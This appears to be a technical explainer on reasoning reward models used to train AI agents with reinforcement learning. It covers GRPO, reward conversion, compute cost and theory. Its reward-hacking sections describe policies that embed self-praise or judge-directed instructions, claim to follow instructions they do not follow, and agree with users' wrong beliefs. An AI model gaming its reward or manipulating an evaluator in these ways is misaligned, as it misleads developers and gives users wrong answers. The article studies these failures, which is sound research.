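# Training AI agents with reward models that reason in writing

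## What a reasoning reward model is and where it sits in training

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it attempt tasks, giving each attempt a numerical reward, and adjusting the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. For some tasks, a program can compute the reward, for instance by comparing an answer with the correct one. For many others, developers use a second model, the reward model, to score the policy's outputs in place of a human or an exact check. A reasoning reward model writes step-by-step reasoning before it gives its score. The reasoning is called the rationale, and the final score or preference is called the verdict. Papers also use the names generative reward model and reasoning judge.

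*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (Fan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents such a model for agents, which are language models that work through a task by calling tools such as a search engine. In one example, the agent had to find the explosive force that Encyclopedia Britannica gives for a catastrophe covered by the website Phys.org in July 2008, then name the US nuclear test with the same yield. It searched the web, identified the event as the Tunguska explosion of 1908 and found two conflicting estimates, 15 megatons and 3.5 to 5 megatons. Without opening the encyclopedia, it settled on 5 megatons, searched for a test of that size and answered "Cannikin" instead of the correct answer, "Bravo".

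The reward model, Agent-RRM, then received the agent's whole trajectory. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) defines a trajectory as the sequence of user inputs, reasoning, tool executions and feedback from the environment. Agent-RRM does not have the correct answer, so it can only assess how the agent worked. Its critique listed the page the agent never opened and the yield it never confirmed. Fan and colleagues gave the agent this critique, and it tried again, opened the Britannica entry, found 15 megatons and answered Bravo.

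That retry did not change the agent's parameters. For training, Fan and colleagues instead use the score that Agent-RRM writes after its reasoning and critique. The score rates the quality of the trajectory from 0 to 1 and goes into the reward used to update the agent.

### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics, uses such scores to update the policy. In each step, the policy makes several separate attempts at a prompt (64 in the original work, eight in the runs of Fan and colleagues). For an agent, each attempt is a full trajectory with its own searches and tool calls. The reward model evaluates the attempts one at a time, writing a rationale and a verdict for each, and a program extracts the numerical score. Fan and colleagues multiply this score by 0.3 and add it to the result of an exact check on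 the final answer to get the attempt's reward.

GRPO then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training raises the probability of the text in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. An older method, proximal policy optimization, needed an additional network about as large as the policy to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead.

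When the reward model gives one score per trajectory, every word that the policy wrote in an attempt receives the same advantage. The sensible first search about the catastrophe and the careless guess that followed it would therefore both become more likely, or both less likely. To keep the policy from changing too abruptly, training caps the benefit of shifting a word's probability far in a single update, and many set-ups add a KL penalty for moving away from the policy's starting behaviour. The loop then repeats with new prompts. Fan and colleagues ran it for 300 steps.

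Dividing by the standard deviation gives the reward model more influence than its weight of 0.3 suggests. Suppose all eight attempts at the nuclear-test question end in a wrong answer. The exact check gives each of them zero, so the policy would learn nothing from this question if that were the only reward. If the reward model gives one attempt 0.6 and the other seven 0.2, the first attempt's advantage is about 2.6 and the others' is about −0.4. The weight doesn't affect these advantages, because it shrinks the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. Scores of 0.21 and 0.20 would produce the same advantages. Whenever the exact check gives all attempts the same mark, the reward model's scores alone determine which way the policy moves, and a slight preference can move it as much as a strong one.

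### Why exact checks are not enough

A verifiable reward comes from an exact check, such as a matching answer or a passed software test. It takes few resources to produce and is hard to dispute. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that exact checks usually need problems with known answers, and that many give feedback only at the end of an attempt, which provides little information about the steps in between.

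Lambert (2025) illustrates the first limit in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* with an imagined user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through tonight. Most people would have a view on which reply is better, but no program can compute it. The second limit matters most for agents, whose attempts are long. Fan and colleagues observe that an exact check on the final answer treats a trajectory that went wrong only at its last step as a total failure.

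The established remedy is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number and no text. Developers take a language model, put one extra layer on top that converts its internal representation into a number, and train it on pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out the usual assumption behind this training, the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives the responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ the scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the probability that a person prefers the first is

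$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If one leads by a point, the probability that it is preferred is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible under the formula. A single score has no meaning by itself, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged.

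A scalar reward model has to score a response in a single pass. A reasoning reward model can first work through the response in writing, such as by redoing a calculation, checking a step against the instructions, or noting a page that the agent skipped. Developers can also sample several rationales for the same response and average the verdicts, and a person can read the rationales afterwards.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a reasoning judge can need at least as much computation as the policy, because it must grade every attempt. They ran the judge on four machines with eight graphics processors each, the same number they used to train the policy.

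### From human comparisons to written judgements

Researchers were using learned rewards several years before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed a person pairs of one- to two-second video clips, asked which was better, and fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to the answers while the policy trained against it. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Researchers later applied this method to language models as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert credits it with enabling ChatGPT's success.

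Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect at scale, so researchers began using language models to supply them. According to Mahan and colleagues, Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 with a model that chose between outputs by following written principles. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues showed that a strong model, given only a prompt, could match human preferences over 80% of the time. These prompted judges could write out their reasons, but they had not been trained specifically to judge.

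Two papers from 2024 provided that training, and both treated reward modelling as ordinary text generation. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) dealt with problems that have right and wrong answers. Its model writes a rationale and is then asked whether the answer is correct. The answer's score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Yes", averaged by default over 32 rationales.

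In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10 and to two other services at $10 each, with 20% off the pair. The solution being scored priced the pair at $8 instead of $16. A scalar reward model gave the solution 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning model recalculated the discount, found the error and gave it 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues tested their reward models by having them pick the best of many candidate solutions. With the reasoning model choosing, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% on grade-school mathematics and from 5% to 45.3% on word-sorting and letter puzzles. On competition mathematics it rose from 28% to 44.6%, even though the reward model had trained only on grade-school problems. These gains overstate what the reasoning contributes, because any decent selector gains something from having many candidates. The paper reports the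 full comparison for a set of abstract algebra questions. A single answer was right 37.9% of the time, selection by a scalar reward model raised this to 50%, and selection by the reasoning model raised it to 53.5%, so most of the gain came from selecting among candidates rather than from the reasoning.

Mahan and colleagues had a language model write rationales for choosing between pairs of responses, and trained it to favour rationales that led to the choice recorded in the data. On held-out pairs of the same kind as the training data, their best reasoning model agreed with the recorded choice 73.9% of the time, about as often as the Bradley-Terry model.

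The difference appeared on RewardBench, a public test set with other kinds of prompts, where the reasoning model scored 81.9%. A version that also generated its verdict as text, but without a rationale, scored 78.9%. In a second experiment, all the models trained on mathematics, code and logic. On data similar to the training data, the scalar models scored around 94% and the reasoning model 90.2%. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reasoning model scored 87.2%, while the Bradley-Terry model scored below chance.

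In these 2024 results on small models, the rationale helped little or not at all on familiar material and a good deal on unfamiliar material. That could matter in reinforcement learning, where the policy keeps changing and its outputs drift away from the reward model's training data. Neither group tested this. Zhang and colleagues left the use of their models in reinforcement learning to future work, and Mahan and colleagues listed reward hacking among the open problems.

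The training of reward models changed again in 2025, when developers used reinforcement learning to train the rationale itself. The 2024 models had mostly learned from collected examples. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had shown how far reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards could improve a model's reasoning. The same method can train a judge if people or a stronger model have already labelled which response is better, because the judge can be rewarded when its verdict matches the label. Fan and colleagues name RM-R1, which first writes a rubric (a list of criteria) and then grades against it, and J1 among the reward models of this generation. Reward models of this type for agents came later and were still scarce when Fan and colleagues published in January 2026.

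### Reward hacking

A reward model is a stand-in for what its developers want, and training pushes the policy towards whatever the stand-in scores highly. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Christiano and colleagues saw a simple case in the video game Pong, in a variant of their experiment where they collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal, and the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless, identical volleys.

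Anyone watching that game can see what has gone wrong. Reward hacking is harder to spot in essays or research reports, and the reward can't be used to detect it because it rises whether or not the writing improves. Researchers therefore use a reference judge, a separate evaluator that plays no part in the reward. Liu, Yu and colleagues identify reward hacking when the score from the judge used in training keeps rising while the score from the reference judge starts to fall. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, explain that training tends to make the scores diverge because, as the policy changes, it produces text further and further from the reward model's training data, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

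One question about reward models that reason is whether the reasoning improves the reward. A fair test would compare such a model with one that has the same base model and training data but gives its verdict directly, and would evaluate the policies trained with each. Liu, Xu and colleagues warn in their survey that accuracy on a fixed set of examples may be a poor guide to the quality of those policies. Yet most of the field's evidence came from fixed examples. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote that the reasoning judges of 2025 had performed well on static benchmarks, but that a systematic study of their effect in training was still missing.

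The other question is whether the policy can learn to exploit the reasoning. The reward model's rationale depends on the text being judged, and in reinforcement learning the policy writes that text. An attempt can contain claims about its own quality, or material that looks like instructions to the judge, and if any of this raises the score, training will reinforce it. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw policies produce such outputs in preliminary runs, and they added a rule against them to the judge's prompt before the main experiments. Even if reasoning makes a reward model more accurate on ordinary attempts, a policy trained for a thousand steps may still find text that gets a higher score than it deserves.

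## How the judgement is trained and turned into a number

Developers usually train a reasoning reward model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a stronger model's rationales. It then writes its own, and reinforcement learning rewards it when its verdict matches a known label. The trained model outputs text, but GRPO needs one number per attempt, so developers must also choose how to convert verdicts into rewards.

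### DeepSeek-GRM: principles, critiques and votes

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built DeepSeek-GRM from Gemma-2-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters. DeepSeek-GRM receives a request and one or more responses. It writes principles, which are criteria suited to that request, critiques the responses under them, and then gives each response a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

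A pilot test had suggested that the principles matter. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote sets of principles, and the researchers kept only those that had led to correct scores. Gemma's accuracy on hard chat comparisons rose from 59.1% to 68.0% with these filtered principles, and to 64.0% with principles it wrote itself. GPT-4o's own unfiltered principles did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy. The researchers therefore trained the reward model to write better principles.

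In the first stage, a larger model, DeepSeek-V2.5, judged each training example three times. The researchers threw out judgements that contradicted the label. They also threw out examples that the model got right all three times, which they considered too easy. To get correct judgements on harder examples, they sometimes told the model which response was best. This worked, but the critiques then sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks, since a model that knows the answer can write a critique to fit it.

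*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a reward model, ReVeR, to copy a teacher's judgements. The teacher writes a rubric after seeing only the instruction, then judges each response separately without knowing which one people preferred. Liu and Wang use the preference labels only to decide whether to keep the finished judgements. Of 41,388 labelled pairs, 73% passed this filter.

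In the second stage, DeepSeek-GRM wrote four judgements per example, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. If $S_i$ is the score given to response $i$, a judgement earned

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{\text{best}} > S_i \text{ for every other response } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where "best" is the response that the label marks as best. For a single response with a known answer, the score had to equal the label. This reward ignores the principles and the critique, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound judgement; some later work also rewards sound rationales. Liu and colleagues needed a strong KL penalty, because with a weak one the reward model collapsed on some kinds of test, including ordinary chat.

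Across four sets of labelled comparisons, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.8% after copying and 69.9% after reinforcement learning. A Bradley-Terry model with the same base and compatible training data averaged 68.6%. But the Bradley-Terry model did better where responses were objectively right or wrong, scoring 66.7% against 59.8% for DeepSeek-GRM.

DeepSeek-GRM gained more from repeated sampling. The researchers ran it several times on the same responses, shuffled their order each time, and added up the scores. The result was 67.9% with one judgement, 70.6% with eight and 71.0% with 32. They also trained a scalar model to predict which judgements were correct. Counting only the half that this model rated highest raised the result to 72.8%, above GPT-4o's 71.3%. They left the training of a policy with DeepSeek-GRM to future work, and said its slowness was an obstacle to large-scale use in reinforcement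 learning.

### Think-RM: one long rationale

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, used the extra computation for a single long rationale instead of many short ones. They took about 10,000 pairs of responses with human preferences and had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write ten rationales for each pair. They kept the longest rationale that reached the right verdict and dropped the pairs on which all ten were wrong. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, to imitate the remaining 6,000 or so examples.

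The long rationales include revised judgements. In one, Think-RM compares two recipes for an Indonesian tofu dish and at first leans towards recipe B, because recipe A breaks off before the end. It then points out that B uses ordinary soy sauce, while the dish typically calls for kecap manis, a sweeter kind, and turns back towards A.

Think-RM then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. On RM-Bench, a test built around subtle errors and misleading style, this cut its average rationale from about 3,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 1,800 and left accuracy at 75%. A model trained on short rationales reached only 68.6%, even with 16 votes that used 6,300 tokens in total. The Bradley-Terry model scored 68.3%. On HelpSteer3, whose examples are more like the training data, the scores were much closer, at 73.3% for Think-RM, 72.2%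 for the voting model and 71.9% for Bradley-Terry. As in Mahan and colleagues' 2024 experiments, reasoning helped most on unfamiliar material.

Researchers disagree about which correct rationales a model should learn to copy. In Hong and colleagues' tests, training on the longest ones worked better than training on the shortest. *ReasonGRM* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead chose rationales to which the model itself assigned high probability, to favour direct reasoning. It multiplied the average probability of the rationale's tokens by that of the answer's tokens and kept the rationale with the highest product. Its model's score on RewardBench rose from 90.4% to 92.3% over three stages of training, but an initial round of reinforcement learning had already raised it to 92.0%, so the choice of rationales explains little of the gain.

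Training on verdicts does not guarantee a better judge than a scalar model. Feng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling*, applied GRPO to several small models without a copying stage. The resulting judges did substantially worse than Bradley-Terry models. One based on Qwen2.5-7B scored 52% on instruction following and 54% on mathematics, where guessing gives 50%. Skipping the copying stage does not fully explain these results, since RM-R1 went through both stages and did about as badly on these tests.

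Feng and colleagues got better results by keeping the Bradley-Terry objective. As in *Generative Verifiers*, their model writes a critique, and its score is the probability it then gives to "Yes". With a 3-billion-parameter base model, their method beat a scalar model by 1.3 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 2.7 on instruction following and 4.4 on mathematics.

### Specialist teachers

General reward models need different skills for different subjects, and training on one subject can make a model worse at judging another. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measured this by adding subjects one at a time. Training on mathematics raised a model's accuracy at judging mathematics from 86.6% to 96.4%. Adding code lowered it to 94.0%, and adding safety lowered it to 92.6%.

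Their remedy, published in October 2026, starts by training three separate reward models with GRPO, one each for mathematics, code and safety. A fourth model, the student, then learns from all three. It writes its own judgement of, say, a piece of code, and the code specialist works out how probable it would have found each token. If the specialist gives token $j_t$ the probability $q(j_t)$ and the student gives it $p(j_t)$, the training signal is

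$$a_t = \log q(j_t) - \log p(j_t)$$

capped at both ends. A positive value makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The student thus gets feedback on every word of its critique, where ordinary GRPO gives the whole critique one mark. Su and colleagues also weight the subjects so that those with long judgements do not dominate, and they can show the specialists written criteria that the student never sees.

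Across eight benchmarks and two base models, the student's average score was 4.6% to 5.6% higher in relative terms than that of a model trained on all subjects at once, or three to four points on a score of 70. But the specialists learned from verdicts alone, so the student may also pick up any of their unsound habits that happened to produce matching verdicts.

A form of rationale that improves accuracy on one type of question can reduce it on another. *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared broad rationales, which cover many criteria, with deep ones, in which the judge first solves the problem itself. After training by copying alone, broad rationales raised accuracy by 1.1 points on preference questions but lowered it by 2.0 points on correctness questions. Deep rationales lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on preference and raised it by 0.6 points on correctness.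 A model trained on both kinds of rationale, each paired with the type of question it suits, improved on both types of question. After reinforcement learning, it averaged 79.4% on five benchmarks, compared with 76.9% for a model trained on unstructured rationales and 76.5% for a leading scalar model.

### From a verdict to a reward

A pointwise reward model scores each response on its own. A pairwise one compares two responses and picks the better one, sometimes rating how much better it is. Pairwise verdicts can depend on which response comes first, so developers often have the model judge both orders or assign the order at random. The reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA language model, combines both approaches. It reads two responses, scores each for helpfulness and also gives the pair a ranking score. NVIDIA trained it on every pair in both orders.

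The simplest conversion takes the score that a pointwise judge writes at the end of its rationale $c$:

$$r(x,y) = s(c)$$

Scoring each attempt on its own takes one judgement per attempt and works even when there is no other attempt to compare it with. However, the scores can be coarse. If a judge gives seven of eight attempts a 7 out of 10, the scores don't show which of the seven is best, and if all eight get a 7, every advantage is zero.

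ReVeR makes its direct score finer by grading each item of a rubric. Some items are hard rules, such as a word limit, which a response either meets or fails. Others are matters of degree, such as vividness, and earn between 0 and 100. If a response meets $h$ hard rules and averages $\bar p$ on the matters of degree, its score is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so an attempt that satisfies one more hard rule scores higher however badly it is written. The judge is meant to run code to check any hard rule that a program can test, instead of counting words itself. When all attempts satisfy the same number of hard rules, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales up the small differences in the second term to the same spread as larger ones.

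A developer can also use the probabilities that the judge assigned to the scores it did not write. The expected score is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s \; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

If the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, the reward is 7.4 instead of 7. This separates attempts that would otherwise tie, without requiring another judgement. But it relies on the probabilities reflecting degrees of quality, and they often do not.

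For pairwise judges, the corresponding method uses the probability of the token that names the winner. The policy first produces a reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$ by always choosing its most probable next token. The judge compares each attempt, labelled A, with this reference:

$$r(x,y) = p(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}, c)$$

Pointwise judges can use the probability of "Yes" in the same way, as Feng and colleagues' model does. The reward runs from 0 to 1 and could in principle show how clearly one response is better, but the probability is usually close to 0 or 1 once the judge has written a rationale. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise judge on HelpSteer3 and found that 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

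The reason is that the judge predicts its verdict after reading its own rationale. If the rationale ends by concluding that A is more accurate, "A" is almost the only natural next word. The judge's uncertainty has not disappeared, but it now lies in which rationale it happens to write:

$$p(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_c p(c \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}})\; p(\text{A} \mid x, y, y_{\text{ref}}, c)$$

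If 70% of the rationales a judge might write favour A, one sample will usually give a reward near 1, sometimes near 0, and almost never 0.7. Expected scores have the same problem when the judge has already settled on a number in its rationale. Removing the rationale restores intermediate values but also removes the reasoning the developers wanted.

Averaging over $k$ separately sampled rationales recovers the missing information:

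$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} s(c_j)$$

With enough samples, the judge's average score in this example would be about 0.7. DeepSeek-GRM adds the scores instead, which has the same effect because GRPO produces identical advantages either way. Averaging requires $k$ judgements per attempt and removes only random error, so a mistake that most of the rationales share will remain.

### Comparing attempts with one another

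GRPO uses only the differences between attempts at the same prompt, so a pairwise judge can compare them directly. With $m$ attempts, the win rate of attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$ is 1 if the judge prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$ and 0 otherwise. This uses each verdict only for its direction, so it does not matter that the probabilities are nearly all-or-nothing. A win rate gives no absolute level, however. Some attempt in a group of bad ones still comes out on top. If the judge ranks the attempts without contradicting itself, the best of eight always gets 1 and the second-best 6/7, whether they are almost identical or far apart.

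Another option is to compare each attempt with $n$ fixed anchor responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$, written in advance by a reference model:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

The anchors do not change as the policy improves, so a given reward means the same thing throughout training. Two attempts that beat the same anchors get the same reward, and two attempts of very different quality can have many anchors between them. The drawback is that when every attempt at a prompt beats all the anchors, the rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

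Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other. Suppose a judge compares each pair of four attempts, A to D, eight times. The table below gives invented results, showing how many times the attempt in the row beat the attempt in the column.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 1 | – | 6 | 8 |
| C | 5 | 2 | – | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

By majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. A, B and C each win two of their three comparisons, for a win rate of 0.67, and D has a win rate of 0. GRPO converts these win rates into an advantage of 0.58 each for A, B and C, and −1.73 for D.

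Wang and colleagues remove such cycles before counting wins. They accept the most lopsided results first and discard any later result that would close a cycle. Here they accept the wins over D, then A over B by 7 to 1, then B over C by 6 to 2. Together these imply that A is better than C, so C's 5-to-3 win over A is discarded. The order is now A, B, C, D, with win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. A third option is to skip the majority votes and score each attempt by its share of all the votes in its comparisons.

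| Attempt | Advantage from wins | After repairing the cycle | From share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 1.34 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.58 | −0.45 | 0.43 |
| D | −1.73 | −1.34 | −1.71 |

The verdicts are the same in all three columns, but training would make C more likely under two of the conversions and less likely under the third. The seemingly minor choice of conversion can therefore determine whether training encourages or discourages a response.

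Hong and colleagues go from verdicts to advantages without calculating a reward first. If $d_{ij}$ is how strongly the judge prefers attempt $i$ to attempt $j$, negative when it prefers $j$, then for a group of $m$ attempts

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{m}{2(m-1)}\sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The formula follows from GRPO's own if every $d_{ij}$ is a difference between two underlying scores, an assumption that a cycle violates. When the judge names only a winner, they set the strength to one divided by the length of the rationale, on the theory that close calls take longer to reason through.

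They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval2, a set of 805 prompts on which a language model compares the policy's answers with another model's. After a correction for length, the policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model won 27.5% of comparisons, and policies trained with pairwise reasoning models won about 32%, whether the rationales were short or long. Before the correction, the policy trained with long rationales won 47.2% and the one trained with short rationales won 40.3%, but the first also wrote longer answers. Think-RM's higher accuracy on difficult test sets therefore did not make its policy better than the one trained with short rationales once length was taken into account. It is hard to tell why the pairwise models did better than Bradley-Terry, because both the reward model and the method of converting its judgements into rewards changed.

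### Ranking-Based Reward Construction

Wang and colleagues isolated the conversion of judgements into rewards more carefully. They found that reasoning reward models were clearly better than scalar ones at ranking responses, but produced only slightly better policies when the reward was the probability of a preference token. Their alternative, Ranking-Based Reward Construction, has one version that counts a response's wins within its group and another that counts its wins over anchors.

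They trained scalar and reasoning reward models on the same 40,500 human preferences, and also gave the reasoning models people's written explanations. They first trained the policy, Llama-3.1-8B, on 6,000 examples, then used GRPO on 7,500 prompts with eight attempts at each. The anchor version used eight anchors per prompt. The table shows the results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before it answers. ArenaHardV2 is a set of 500 difficult user requests, and MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems.

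| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% |
| Token probability, with rationale | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% |
| Token probability, no rationale | 35.1% | 8.0% | 43.6% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% |
| Wins over anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% |
| Wins over anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% |

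The main gains are from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on ArenaHardV2. Each is measured against the better of the two token-probability baselines, and the higher score uses eight votes per comparison. Without voting, the anchor version still gains 3.6 and 3.0 points.

Language models (GPT-4o and GPT-5) grade both benchmarks. The researchers also used GPT-4o to choose which checkpoint of each policy to keep, following AlpacaEval2's procedure. A policy that had learned to write what language models like, without becoming more useful, could therefore do well at every stage. MATH-500 provides a partial check because a program scores it, and the best policy scored five points higher on it than the better token-probability baseline.

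Wang and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came simply from more judging. Using 3-billion-parameter reward models, they gave the token-probability method as many judgements as the ranking methods. On AlpacaEval2, the token-probability method reached 32.8%, compared with 36.4% for wins within the group and 35.8% for wins over anchors. On MATH-500, the results were 45.2%, 45.6% and 46.4%, in the same order. Ranking therefore did better with the same number of judgements, but mostly on AlpacaEval2, where a language model did the grading.

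Liu and Wang found evidence that this difference matters. Among the pairwise, rubric-based reward models they compared, the one that agreed best with human preferences produced a policy that claimed to have followed the instructions. That policy did worse than before training on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether responses follow instructions. ReVeR, which scores each response separately, agreed with human preferences more often on average than larger pairwise models and produced better policies overall.

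### The cost of judging

A reasoning reward model has to generate hundreds or thousands of tokens for every judgement. Comparing every pair in a group of $m$ outputs once takes $m(m-1)/2$ judgements, so doubling the group roughly quadruples the work.

| Method | Judgements for $m$ attempts | With 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One direct score each | $m$ | 16 |
| Average of eight scores | $8m$ | 128 |
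| Eight fixed anchors | $8m$ | 128 |
| Every pair, once | $m(m-1)/2$ | 120 |
| Every pair, in both orders | $m(m-1)$ | 240 |

*Nemotron 3 Nano* trained on 128 prompts per step, with 16 attempts at each. Scoring each attempt once would take 2,048 judgements per step, while comparing every pair of attempts at the same prompt would take 15,360. If each rationale were about 1,100 tokens long, as Think-RM's were on HelpSteer3, the pairwise judge would generate about 17 million tokens for a single update of the policy. Some developers still compare every pair. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes doing so with a reasoning reward model of 235 billion parameters.

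Anchors reduce the number of judgements only when groups are large. With eight attempts, comparing each one with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28. Eight anchors need fewer comparisons once there are at least 18 attempts. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that training took 10.6 hours with anchors and 13.2 without, and they credit the shorter time to writing the anchors in advance. Training with the scalar model took 8.2 hours. These modest differences depended on running eight copies of the reward model in parallel while the policy trained.

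Some methods compare attempts using fewer judgements. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one attempt at random as a pivot and compares each of the others with it in both orders, which takes $2(m-1)$ judgements for $m$ attempts, or 30 for a group of 16. Every reward then depends on how informative that one attempt is. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares new attempts with a small, changing pool of earlier ones, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the incomplete results to estimate each attempt's score. It uses the judge only when an exact check gives every attempt in a group the same mark. On competition mathematics and coding, this beat exact checks alone by 7.6% on average.

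*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) runs the reward model five times in parallel and writes out full reasoning only when the results don't agree enough. This avoids unnecessary reasoning in easy cases, but if the reward model were consistently wrong about some kind of response, its results would still agree and the reasoning would be skipped there too.

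## What theory predicts when a policy is trained against a fallible reward model

A reward model that consistently overrates some kind of response can look accurate in a test if such responses are rare, but training can then make them common. Theory helps predict when this will happen and which errors are dangerous.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

The usual training objective, as Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give it in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, is the expected reward minus a KL penalty:

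$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy before training, and the KL divergence measures how far apart they are. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the policy that maximises this objective, by setting its derivative to zero for each possible response while keeping the probabilities' sum at one:

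$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy therefore multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

Suppose an exploit scores 1.0 and an honest answer scores 0.8. The best policy multiplies the starting odds of the exploit against the honest answer by $e^{0.2/\beta}$, which is about 55 if $\beta$ is 0.05 and about 22,000 if $\beta$ is 0.02. If the starting policy produced the exploit once in 10,000 attempts and honest answers the rest of the time, the best policy would produce the exploit 0.5% of the time under the stronger penalty ($\beta = 0.05$) and 69% of the time under the weaker one ($\beta = 0.02$).

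Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse the general case. If bad responses have a starting probability of $\epsilon$ and the reward model overrates them by a margin $\gamma$, they make up half of the best policy's output when

$$\beta = \frac{\gamma}{\log\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}}$$

In the example, this happens at a $\beta$ of about 0.022. An exploit a hundred times rarer would still take over at about 0.014. Rarity gives little protection because it enters the formula only through a logarithm. But it makes the flaw harder to detect in tests, since the reward model's average error on the starting policy's outputs shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$.

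Dandapanthula and colleagues calculated the effect for a real language model. The model answered trivia questions after a user said they believed a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two responses, the correct answer and the user's, so that they could compute the best policy exactly. The starting policy was wrong 3.1% of the time. With a $\beta$ of 0.25, the best policy was wrong 37.7% of the time. After the researchers corrected the judge on 256 answers sampled from the starting policy, the best policy was still wrong more than 33% of the time, because 97% of the sampled answers were correct and gave no information about the flaw.

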